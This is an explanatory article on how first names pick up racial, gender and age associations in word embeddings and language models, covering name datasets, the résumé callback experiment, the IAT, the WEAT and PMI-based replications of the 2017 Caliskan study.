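# How first names pick up demographic associations in word embeddings and language models

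## What a first name reveals and how a model represents it

Parents of different races, ethnic groups and generations choose different first names, and most names go mainly to girls or mainly to boys. A stranger who knows only that someone is named Lakisha or Greg can therefore often guess that person's race, gender or generation.

Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and language models, which predict the next word of a text, pick up much of the same information from the text they learn from. Both learn which words appear near which others, and names appear near different words depending on who bears them and who writes about them. A model can therefore link a name to a group without anyone labelling the name as female or Black. An incidental association is a link between a name and a group or quality that a model learns in this way, as a by-product of modelling text.

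### Names as evidence about people

American researchers usually get data on the gender of first names from the Social Security Administration, which counts the names on applications for Social Security cards. For 1990, it counted 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys named Taylor, so a Taylor born that year has about a 52% chance of being a girl. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, therefore use Taylor as a roughly unisex name. But they label each name in their data with the gender that has more births, so Taylor gets the same female label as a name given to girls 99% of the time, even though nearly half of the Taylors born in 1990 were boys.

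The Social Security Administration warns in *Background information for popular names* that it does not edit the entries in its name counts, so the sex listed with a name may be incorrect. It counts each spelling as a separate name, such as Caitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelynn, and leaves out names with fewer than five occurrences in an area to protect privacy.

The Social Security tables don't record race, so Wolfe and Caliskan use the Tzioumis list, which combines three sets of American mortgage records in which applicants stated their own race and ethnicity. For each of 4,250 first names, the list gives the share of bearers in each of six groups. These names cover an estimated 85.6% of the US population. Mortgage applicants are adults and mostly have jobs, so the shares are less accurate for groups such as schoolchildren or recent immigrants. Wolfe and Caliskan again label each name with the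 group that has the largest share. Matching the two sources leaves 3,757 names across two genders and four racial groups.

Researchers label names by majority because their tests compare sets of names, and each name has to go into one set. This loses little information if every name is strongly skewed. But because racial groups differ so much in size, the rule can label a name White even when a larger share of Black people have it. If a population has six White people for every Black person, and a name is three times as common among Black people as among White people, the name has six White bearers for every three Black ones. The majority rule therefore labels it White, even though the name triples the odds that a person is Black, from 1:6 to 3:6.

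In a check of the Tzioumis list on 20,000 mortgage applicants, half of the Hispanic applicants had a first name whose bearers were at least 65% Hispanic, but most of the Black applicants had one whose bearers were less than 20% Black. A set of majority-Black names therefore leaves out most of the Black people in that sample, and results for the set may not apply to them.

### The résumé experiment

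*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known demonstration that a name can change how people treat someone. The two economists used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find the names with the highest frequency in one racial group relative to the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would expect someone with that name to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many respondents did not identify them as Black.

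Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly chose which résumé carried a Black-associated name, such as Lakisha Washington, and which carried a White-associated name, such as Emily Walsh.

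Employers called or emailed back for 9.65% of the résumés with White-associated names and 6.45% of those with Black-associated names. With 2,435 résumés in each group, that was about 235 callbacks compared with 157, or 50% more. The economists estimated that a White-associated name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-associated names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-associated names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

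Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the names caused the difference in callbacks, but it is harder to say which of their associations was responsible. They point out that their résumés only suggest race, that some employers may have missed the suggestion, and that people with racially distinctive names may not be typical of their group. A name may also suggest social class. They tested this with data on the education of mothers who chose each name and found little relationship with callbacks, though whether any list of names can validly represent a group is still disputed. They also acknowledge that callbacks are a crude outcome because they don't measure job offers or wages.

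### From neighbouring words to vectors

An employer in Chicago learned what "Lakisha" suggests by living in the United States, but word embeddings are built from text alone. The distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar surroundings, offers a reason why text should be enough. The linguist Zellig Harris made it explicit in 1954, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a reader who does not know the word "difficult" but sees it beside "decision" and "steep hill", where "hard" has appeared before, and concludes that the two words mean much the same. Names work similarly. Someone who has never come across the name Siobhan, and reads that Siobhan had left her coat on the train, can infer from "her" that people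 called Siobhan are probably female.

The simplest way to make this into arithmetic is to count. Choose a window, say four words on either side, go through a large body of text (a corpus), and note how often each other word falls inside the window around the word of interest. Each such event is a co-occurrence. In their chapter on embeddings, Jurafsky and Martin give counts of this kind from Wikipedia:

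| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which just means an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin. Two words with similar neighbours have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this as the cosine of the angle between them:

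cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information". The maximum is 1, for arrows that point the same way, and 0 means a right angle. Negative values are possible, though not with raw counts. Dividing by length matters particularly for names, because a common name has large counts in nearly every column and would otherwise look close to far too many words. Raw counts are also inflated by chance co-occurrences between frequent words, so researchers often replace them with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares each count with the count expected by chance.

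Two words can be associated in two ways. "Wrote" and "book" have a first-order association because they appear near each other more often than they would by chance. "Wrote" and "said" have a second-order association because they appear near the same other words, whether or not they appear together. The cosine between two rows of the table measures second-order association, so a name can end up close to an occupation in an embedding even if the two never appear near each other in the text.

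Real count vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so they have tens of thousands of entries, mostly zeros. Most embeddings in use have only 50 to 1,000 entries, and an algorithm learns them. Word2vec, the standard example, dates from 2013. It gives every word a random vector and then works through the text. When "apricot" appears beside "jam", the algorithm shifts their vectors so that the two words fit together better. It also draws a few random words that were not there, such as "Tolstoy", and shifts their vectors away from that of "apricot". (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one as the word of interest and one as a neighbour.) GloVe, another widely used method, learns its vectors from co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus.

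The correct answers in this training procedure all come from the text, so no person decides what a name should mean. If "she" and "nurse" often appear near a name, its vector moves closer to the vectors of other words that often appear near them. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures these associations by comparing the cosine similarities between two sets of names and two sets of other words, as the Implicit Association Test in psychology compares people's reaction times.

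### Language models and tokens

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. "Taylor" has one vector whether it names a girl in a novel, names a boy in a school newsletter or is the surname of a president. A language model instead computes a contextual representation, a separate vector for the word in each sentence. It starts with the same vector for "Taylor" in "Taylor parked her car" and "President Taylor" but ends with a different one for each.

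Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. Training adjusts the model over an enormous corpus to make the word that actually came next more probable. Some older models, such as BERT, instead predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Through training, a model learns grammar, facts about the world, and associations. For example, a model repeatedly trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to connect professors only with male pronouns.

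The pressure to learn such associations is even stronger for names. A model that favours "she" after "Emily said that" will predict ordinary English better than one that treats "she" and "he" as equally likely. Some link between names and gender therefore helps the model do its task well, and it would be odd to call all of it an error.

A language model works with tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a piece of one. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which common words tend to have their own entry and rarer ones do not. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of Emily, which a tokenizer may keep whole (a single-token name), and Emilee, which it may cut into "Emi" and "lee" (a split name). The model looks up a stored vector for each token, much like a static embedding, and its layers then mix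 in information from the surrounding tokens. Emily has its own stored vector, learned from occurrences of that name, but the model has to put Emilee together from pieces that also occur in other words.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Reports about names and models tend to conflate co-occurrence in text, association in a model, demographic inference and unequal treatment. Each can occur without the next. For example, suppose that nine in ten people with the invented name Orvela are women.

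Co-occurrence is a property of text, and a model trained on that text may not reflect it. For example, if "Orvela" appears within four words of "nurse" six times in a corpus of a billion words, those six sentences change the name's vector very little, and an embedding with a limited vocabulary may leave out such a rare word altogether.

An association is a property of the numbers inside a model or of the probabilities it computes. Suppose the corpus gains a long-running hospital serial with several nurses called Orvela, some of them men. The vector for "Orvela" then has a higher cosine with "nurse" than the vectors of most names do. But the serial uses "he" and "she" about equally after the name, so the model associates Orvela with an occupation but has no useful estimate of gender, and gives even odds when asked whether Orvela is a man or a woman.

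Demographic inference means estimating from a person's name which group they belong to. After training on more ordinary text, the model assigns a 90% probability that Orvela is a woman, which matches the birth records. It may still give a résumé the same score under Orvela as under Greg.

Unequal treatment is a difference in that score, or in any other decision or service, when only the name changes. A name swap is an experiment that changes only the name and compares the outputs. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran one on employers. Their study also separates the last two things on the list. The survey in Chicago measured what race people inferred from a name, and the callbacks measured what employers did.

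Language models also treat names differently for reasons beyond the demographics they infer. *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation by An (2025), found that models' representation of gender in first names only partly explains their biased predictions of people's occupations. It also found that group associations and the way a tokenizer splits a name both contribute to differences in how models treat names. So a model could score Orvela below Greg only because Orvela is rare and split into several tokens, without any estimate of gender playing a part. Researchers can't separate these causes by swapping names alone. Nayeem and Rafiei make the same point about names with similar social associations. Replacing Emily with Emilee barely changes what a human reader learns about the applicant, but it can change the model's input from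 one familiar token to two fragments.

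## The 2017 test of American names in web-trained word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) found that a widely used word embedding places White-associated American first names closer to pleasant words than it places Black-associated ones. Their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, appeared in *Science*. The same three researchers had posted a draft in August 2016 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). The two versions report nearly the same numbers for names but differ in the strength of their claims. Both use the WEAT, which the researchers modelled on a psychological test of people's associations.

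### The Implicit Association Test

It is easy to say "hello" to men's faces and names and "goodbye" to women's faces and names. If someone instead has to say "hello" to men's faces and women's names, and "goodbye" to women's faces and men's names, most answers come more slowly, because the person doesn't associate the things that share a response. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) turned this thought experiment into the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*.

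In their experiment on race, students sat at a computer and sorted first names and ordinary words with two keys. The test had five steps:

1. The student pressed the left key for Black names, such as Latonya, and the right key for White names, such as Meredith.
2. The student pressed the left key for pleasant words, such as "lucky", and the right key for unpleasant ones, such as "poison".
3. Names and words alternated, so the left key now meant a Black name or a pleasant word, and the right key a White name or an unpleasant word.
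4. The student practised sorting the names with the keys swapped.
5. Names and words alternated again, but now White names shared a key with pleasant words.

Half of the students did the two combined tasks in the opposite order. The test result is the difference in response time between the two tasks.

The 26 students, all White, answered an average of 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The difference was 1.30 standard deviations for men's names and 1.03 for women's names, both above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. Only one student was faster with the opposite pairing. Yet on a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 rated Black people at least as favourably as White people, and the IAT results correlated only weakly with the attitudes students reported (an average correlation of 0.14).

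Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that familiarity could have affected their result, because the students knew the White names better than the Black ones and people tend to like what is familiar. But they argued that familiarity can't explain all their findings. In an earlier experiment, students found it easier to pair flowers than insects with pleasant words, even though the insect names on the list are more common in English than the flower names. This shows that the IAT can detect something other than familiarity, but familiarity may still have contributed to the result for names.

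### How the WEAT works

An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, on the assumption that a high cosine between two words corresponds to a fast response when they share a key. The calculation begins with a single name w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words. The name's association score is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

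A name whose average cosine is 0.25 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant words therefore scores 0.10. Caliskan and colleagues use sets of words because many words have several meanings, which makes any single cosine unreliable.

The next step compares two equally large sets of names, X and Y. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y, and the effect size is

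d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all names in X and Y)

Suppose X has two names that score 0.10 and 0.06, and Y has two that score −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0, so the difference is 0.08. The mean of all four scores is 0.04, and they lie 0.06, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 away from it. The squares of these distances average 0.002, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.002, or about 0.045. The effect size is 0.08 divided by the unrounded standard deviation, or about 1.79.

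The effect size of 1.79 is close to the maximum of 2, which occurs when all the names in X have one score and all the names in Y have a single lower score. But the difference of 0.08 is small, because cosines can range from −1 to 1. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would not change. A large effect size means that the two sets of names overlap little, however close together all the scores are.

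Researchers often judge WEAT effect sizes by psychologists' thresholds of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, as in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026). These thresholds apply only loosely, because psychologists usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within each group, whereas the WEAT divides it by the spread of all the names together, which includes the gap between the groups. In the example, the spread within each set is only 0.02, so the usual method would give an effect size of 4.

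The last step is a permutation test, which checks how easily chance could produce the difference. It regroups the same names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one. (The text in both versions of the paper describes permuting the attribute words, but the formula regroups the names.) The four names in the example can be divided in six ways, and none gives a larger difference than the original grouping. The formula therefore gives a p-value of zero, but counting the original grouping, as statisticians usually do, makes it one in six. This is far above the usual threshold of 0.05, despite the effect size of 1.79. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) gives as its reason for the permutation test that a large effect size can result from a chance arrangement of the vectors. With 16 names in each set there are about 601 million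 groupings, so a very small p-value is possible.

Like the IAT, the WEAT measures relative association. Adding 0.10 to every score in the example would leave the effect size unchanged, although all four names would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) found this pattern for real names in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text and longer lists of positive and negative words. Both White-associated and Black-associated names were closer to the positive words than to the negative ones, but the difference was larger for White-associated names. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that two tests can have similar effect sizes but quite different underlying patterns.

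### The results for names

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages with 840 billion tokens, or roughly words. The download contains a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different tokens. Using ready-made vectors left the researchers fewer choices that could sway the result, and programmers were already using the same vectors in software. The researchers also took all their word lists from earlier studies.

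The 1998 experiment used 50 White and 50 Black names. Some of the Black names were too rare in the web text to have a GloVe vector, so Caliskan and colleagues deleted them and an equal number of White names, which they chose at random. This left 32 names in each group. They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, and repeated everything with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The table gives the effect sizes, with the number of names per group in brackets:

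| Names compared | Attribute words | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names from the 1998 IAT | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.41 (32) | 0.58 (32) |
| White and Black names from the résumé experiment | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.50 (16) | 1.24 (18) |
| White and Black names from the résumé experiment | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 1.28 (16) | 0.72 (18) |
| Male and female names | 8 career, 8 family | 1.81 (8) | 1.89 (8) |
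| Young and old people's names | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 1.21 (8) | −0.08 (8) |

The first four GloVe results are the same in the draft and in Science. The published version adds the test of young and old people's names. The p-value given for the original IAT on race also differs, at one in a million in the draft and one in 100,000 in Science, but this does not affect the embedding results.

In the draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that every test had also produced a significant and large effect with word2vec, but they gave no effect sizes. The supplement to the Science paper lists them, and they are less uniform than the draft suggested. The researchers still describe every effect as large except the one for young and old people's names, although two of these, 0.58 and 0.72, are below the conventional threshold.

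If the scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, the effect size of 1.41 with GloVe would mean that a random White name scores higher than a random Black name about 92% of the time. The 0.58 with word2vec would mean about 67%. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker word2vec results to the smaller Google News corpus. They say that uncommon names appear too rarely in its roughly 100 billion tokens to give reliable vectors. But the résumé names have an effect size of 1.24 in the same embedding with the same pleasant and unpleasant words, so the effect size depends heavily on which names represent each group.

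The result may also depend on which unpleasant words are used. The list of 25 includes "jail", "poverty", "murder" and "divorce" as well as "filth" and "vomit". A name could end up near some of these words because news stories often mention its bearers in connection with crime or poverty, even if no writer expresses dislike of them. The list of eight has more words of plain judgement, such as "horrible", "nasty" and "awful". With that list, the effect for the résumé names falls from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec. Subjects like crime may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it, and some of the fall could be noise from the shorter list.

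Caliskan-Islam and colleagues went further with the résumé names and made the large assumption that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview. The embedding favours the same group as the employers in Boston and Chicago did, but with only two groups there was an even chance of that. A better test would check whether the individual names with higher scores also received more callbacks, but neither version of the paper includes one. In Science, the researchers present the result more cautiously, as additional evidence that implicit biases help explain the employers' behaviour.

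The largest effect, 1.81, was for the association of gender with career and family, and it was measured with only eight names for each gender. John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill are closer to words such as "salary" and "office", while Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna are closer to words such as "wedding" and "children". Sutton and colleagues found a clear separation for the same names but only minor differences with a much longer list of baby names, so the original names are a poor guide to male and female names in general. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) similarly criticizes the whole literature because the word lists are usually small and many studies have no neutral words for comparison, which makes it hard to know how large a difference arises between arbitrary sets of words.

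Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the embedding's effect sizes with those for people, because the "subjects" of the WEAT are words. The IAT's effect size depends on how much people differ from each other, and the WEAT's on how much names do. The embedding's scores of 1.41 for race and 1.81 for gender and career therefore don't show that it is more biased than people, although the IAT scores are lower, at 1.17 in the original test on race and 0.72 in an online test on gender and career with almost 39,000 participants. The p-values also differ in meaning. A tiny p-value for the IAT suggests that other students like those tested would show the same preference, while a tiny p-value for the WEAT means that few other groupings of the same names would show such a large difference. The WEAT's p-value is not evidence about other writers or other text.

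### Names that both women and men have

Caliskan and colleagues also tested whether a name's vector reflects the percentage of its bearers who are women. They grouped names from the 1990 US census into ten-point bands by this percentage and selected the most popular names in each band. The 50 names they used include Kelly, Taylor, Jordan, Chris and Leslie. Some names, like Will, are also ordinary words, and their vectors mix the two uses, so the researchers dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were farthest from the average of all the name vectors.

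They then gave each name a gender score, using a variant of the WEAT for single words, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT):

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B)

Here A contains eight female words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", and B contains eight male words. The division adjusts for how much the name's cosine similarities vary from word to word.

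The correlation between this score and the percentage of people with the name who are women is 0.84 in both versions of the paper, on a scale where 1 means that all the names lie on a straight line. The score therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in the percentages. The correlation was higher, 0.90, between the gender scores of 50 occupations and the percentage of their workers who were women in 2015. The researchers suggest that the result for names may be weaker because the census data were old.

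Unlike a majority label, this score can place a name such as Taylor between the mostly male and the mostly female ones. The score probably reflects pronoun use, since writers use "she" and "her" near a name roughly as often as they write about women who have it. People don't write about everyone equally, so the share of a name's mentions that refer to women can differ from the share of its bearers who are women. That may account for some of the remaining variation. The correlation is also high partly because the names are spread evenly from mostly male to mostly female. Ranking 50 names that all had between 45% and 55% women would be harder.

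### Why one association is a fact and the other a prejudice

The gender and pleasantness scores come from the same vectors, which GloVe learned from the words that appear around each name. The calculation does not distinguish knowledge from prejudice.

A name's gender score can be checked against the census, which records how many people called Leslie are women, and on the whole these scores are right. But no fact about people called Latoya corresponds to the closeness of their name to "filth" and "vomit" in the embedding. That closeness reflects how people write, and a reader would be mistaken to take it as information about people called Latoya.

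In the draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" to mean any prior information and "prejudice" to mean harmful bias. They argue that only its consequences distinguish prejudice from other bias. If so, no algorithm could find the prejudices in an embedding without some knowledge of the society that produced the text. In Science, they call the harmful associations "stereotyped" and keep "prejudiced" for actions based on them. In the draft's example of such an action, a simple program rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. Reviews that mention actors with Black-associated names would tend to get lower ratings than the same reviews with White-associated names.

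The association of women's names with family partly reflects real differences in the work that women and men have done. But it would still be unfair to assume that a job applicant called Amy cares less about a career than one called Greg.

When someone said that this research had proved prejudices true, Bryson (2017) replied in the blog post *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True* that it had shown only that some biases reflect aspects of historical reality. Other biases have no such basis. People find it easier to pair good things with the right hand and bad things with the left, though for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. And when Greenwald and colleagues tested Korean Americans and Japanese Americans, each group found its own names easier to pair with pleasant words, and they can't both be right about whose names are more pleasant. Bryson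 suspected that the names of whoever dominates a culture pick up pleasant associations, but had not yet tested this.

### Whether language alone can transmit prejudice

GloVe vectors are built only from word statistics, yet they reproduce associations that psychologists found in people. Ordinary text must therefore contain enough information to produce these associations. People are exposed to ordinary language too, so they might acquire the same associations by learning to speak and read, without being taught to dislike a group or having bad experiences with its members.

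Caliskan and colleagues propose this as a new null hypothesis. They argue that researchers should show that a prejudiced decision was not just "unthinking reproduction of statistical regularities absorbed with language" before attributing it to explicit beliefs or institutions. In the draft, they add that they don't necessarily expect this explanation to be true in most cases. They think it should be tested first because it is the simplest.

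The claim about machines became more cautious between the versions. According to the draft, AI that learns from our language "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices". The word "necessarily" was cut from the title for Science, and the published paper concludes that a system which learns enough language to understand and produce it will also acquire historical associations, "some of which can be objectionable". Caliskan still used the stronger wording in an interview for Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, saying that AI trained on human language will "necessarily imbibe these biases". The experiments support the weaker claim better, because one of the two embeddings tested showed no preference for young people's names over old people's.

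Bryson acknowledges in a footnote to the blog post that the study showed children could learn prejudice from word use, which makes it more likely that they do, but did not show that they do. In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis call the idea that people really learn this way the "causal embedding hypothesis" and say that surprisingly little work has tested it directly. They also say that people's biases "almost certainly" influence their language. Both influences can exist at once, but the second makes it hard to treat language as a separate explanation to rule out first, since discrimination by employers or courts also changes what people write about a group.

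The amount of text is another difficulty. In the draft, the researchers compare GloVe's exposure to language with that of any human, but reading GloVe's 840 billion words of training text aloud at 150 words a minute, day and night, would take more than 10,000 years. Caliskan and Lewis describe evidence that much less text may be enough. In one study, embeddings trained on popular books for children under six linked men with careers and women with family, and the gender biases were stronger than in a similar amount of adult fiction. A second study, which also covered speech to children, films and television, found biases of about the same size in language for children and for adults. Both studies were about gender, so they don't show whether children could learn racial associations of names in the same way.

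If language shapes people's associations, people exposed to more biased language should be more biased. The 2017 study can't test this, because an embedding merges everyone who wrote the text into one average. If half of the writers strongly favoured White names and the other half had no preference, the result could look the same as if all of them had a mild preference. Caliskan and Lewis report a comparison of 25 languages that comes closer to a test. Embeddings for 22 of the languages linked men with careers and women with home, and the strength of the link correlated moderately with the IAT scores of each language's speakers, in a dataset of more than 650,000 tests. But countries differ in many other ways that could affect both the language and the scores. The comparison also used words such as "man" and "woman" instead of first names, which have no direct translations.

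A similar question arises about Black Americans, many of whom read the same web pages as White Americans. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote in the draft that African Americans also associate White names with pleasant words, though less strongly. They cited the 1998 IAT paper, but its race experiment had only White participants. According to Caliskan and Lewis, later studies found no such bias among Black Americans, or even found the opposite bias. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which everyone absorbs the same associations from a common language. Caliskan and Lewis suggest that Black and White Americans live in partly separate communities and so hear different language. This is plausible, but testing it would require large collections of text from each community.

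Caliskan and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 50 Black names from the original IAT, so their main result applies only to names common enough on the web to have a vector. The remaining names still differ in how often they appear, and this difference could be another explanation for the result. The students in 1998 sorted all 50 names, including those too rare for GloVe. Someone who has never come across the name Latisha can guess from its resemblance to Latoya and Latonya that its bearer is probably Black, and then apply whatever associations they have with the group. GloVe can't do this because it stores one vector for each whole word and ignores spelling.

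## Counting the words that appear near names

The individual numbers in a 300-number GloVe vector have no readable meaning, so the 2017 test could not show what in the text puts White-associated names closer than Black-associated names to pleasant words. Plain counts of neighbouring words are much easier to inspect. If the same difference appears in the counts, writers put pleasant words near White-associated names more often than near Black-associated names. If it doesn't, the association must come from indirect links between words or from the training method.

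### Pointwise mutual information

PMI, which compares how often a name and a word appear together with what chance predicts, has the formula

PMI(name, word) = log₂ [ P(name, word) / (P(name) × P(word)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the pair appears together exactly as often as chance predicts. With base-2 logarithms, each extra point doubles that frequency, so a PMI of 1 means twice as often as chance predicts.

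Suppose a corpus has one million text windows, and the word "wonderful" appears in 2,000 of them, or one in 500. By chance alone, we would expect one in 500 of the windows containing any given name to also contain "wonderful".

| Windows with the name | Expected with "wonderful" | Actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |

The most common of the three names appears near "wonderful" most often but has no association with it. The rarest has the highest PMI, based on a single window. Even if that name were unrelated to the word, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such window, so in a list of 25 equally common words, two or three would probably reach a PMI of 3.3 by luck. If the writer of that passage had chosen "marvellous" instead, the count would be zero and the PMI would be minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

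Researchers often avoid infinite values by using positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) defend this by arguing that people easily think of positive associations, such as Canada and snow, but struggle to think of negative ones, such as Canada and desert. The drawback is that a common name that hardly ever appears near "wonderful" gets the same zero as a name too rare to have had much chance of appearing near it.

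Counts have the advantage that we can calculate their uncertainty. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) measure a name's gender association as the logarithm of the probability that the name appears near female words divided by the probability that it appears near male words. The standard error is approximately √(1/f + 1/m), where f and m are the name's counts near female and male words and the logarithm is natural. If the two sets of words are equally common, a name seen three times near female words and once near male words has a ratio of 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 29. With counts of 300 and 100, the ratio is still 3, but the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 3.8.

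Valentini and colleagues used this measure to repeat the 2017 test of names shared by women and men, on text from Wikipedia. PMI scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the percentage of each name's bearers who are women, compared with 0.75 for both GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on the same text. Giving more weight to names with more reliable counts lowered the PMI figure to 0.75. Counting neighbouring words therefore works about as well as training an embedding for measuring the gender of names.

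### The WEAT repeated with counts

In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, Apsel and Jones (2025) did the same for all ten WEATs from 2017, including the three on race. They used part of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and a window of five words on each side. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed very common words such as "the", which left about 67.2 million tokens.

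They kept the WEAT's word lists and effect size formula, but replaced cosine similarity with one of two scores. The first-order score is the PPMI between a name and an attribute word. The second-order score takes the words with the highest PMI for the name and adds up how strongly they are associated with the attribute word. It then does the same starting from the attribute word. If "birthday" and "winner" often appear near both "Emily" and "lucky", the second-order score for "Emily" and "lucky" is high even if the two never appear near each other.

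The table gives the effect sizes for the five tests that involve names, with the number of names per group in the first column and p-values in brackets:

| Names compared | Attribute words | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black, 1998 IAT (39) | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 0.92 (<0.001) | 0.91 (<0.001) |
| White and Black, résumé experiment (18) | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 0.82 (0.003) | 0.54 (0.059) |
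| White and Black, résumé experiment (18) | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 0.63 (0.024) | −0.18 (0.705) |
| Male and female (8) | 8 career, 8 family | 1.67 (<0.001) | 1.40 (0.002) |
| Young and old people's (8) | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 0.88 (0.047) | 0.56 (0.146) |

All five associations are present in first-order counts, so no embedding is needed to produce them. Of all ten tests, nine were significant with first-order scores and five with second-order scores. The first-order effects for race are smaller than the 1.28 to 1.50 that Caliskan and colleagues found with GloVe. But GloVe's training corpus was 12,500 times larger, and noisy scores from a small corpus make effect sizes smaller. The difference therefore doesn't show that GloVe exaggerates the associations in the text.

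The second-order results for race are less consistent. The last two race tests use the same names, but the effect found with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words disappears with eight of each. Apsel and Jones say the size of the lists or the particular words could be responsible. If it is the words, the indirect association may be mostly with subjects such as crime, which are more common in the longer lists.

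### What lies behind the effect sizes

A WEAT effect size combines four averages into one number, and Apsel and Jones also looked at each average separately. In the first-order counts for the 1998 IAT names, both groups of names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, but the margin was larger for White-associated names. Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in GloVe vectors. For the résumé names with the longer word list, the margin for Black-associated names was too small to distinguish from zero.

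In second-order scores, the 1998 White-associated names were about equally close to pleasant and unpleasant words, while the Black-associated names were closer to unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may express positive views directly and negative views more indirectly, especially about marginalised groups. This is a guess, and the result for the shorter word list doesn't support it.

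The whole career and family effect came from women's names. Men's names appeared equally often near both kinds of words. Women's names appeared near career words less often than men's names did, and near family words more often. Describing the result as men's names going with careers and women's names with family would therefore be wrong, although the effect size fits that description.

### Zero counts

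In the first race test, the largest difference between the groups was that White-associated names had higher PPMI than Black-associated names with both pleasant and unpleasant words. Both differences were much clearer statistically than the tendency within either group to have higher PPMI with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. This is odd because PMI is supposed to correct for how common a name is.

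Zero counts are a possible explanation. Suppose writers put a name near pleasant words four times as often as chance predicts, and near unpleasant words twice as often. With enough text, the name's PPMI is 2 for pleasant words and 1 for unpleasant ones, a margin of 1. If the name occurs only 100 times in the corpus, counting five words on each side gives it 1,000 neighbours. A word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens should be among them 0.01 times by chance, so a pleasant word of that frequency has about a 4% probability of appearing near the name, and an unpleasant one about 2%. A single appearance gives a PMI of 6.6, but nearly all the words never appear near the name and score zero, so the averages are about 0.27 for pleasant words and 0.13 for unpleasant ones. The margin has shrunk from 1 to about 0.13, although people write about the name in the same way.

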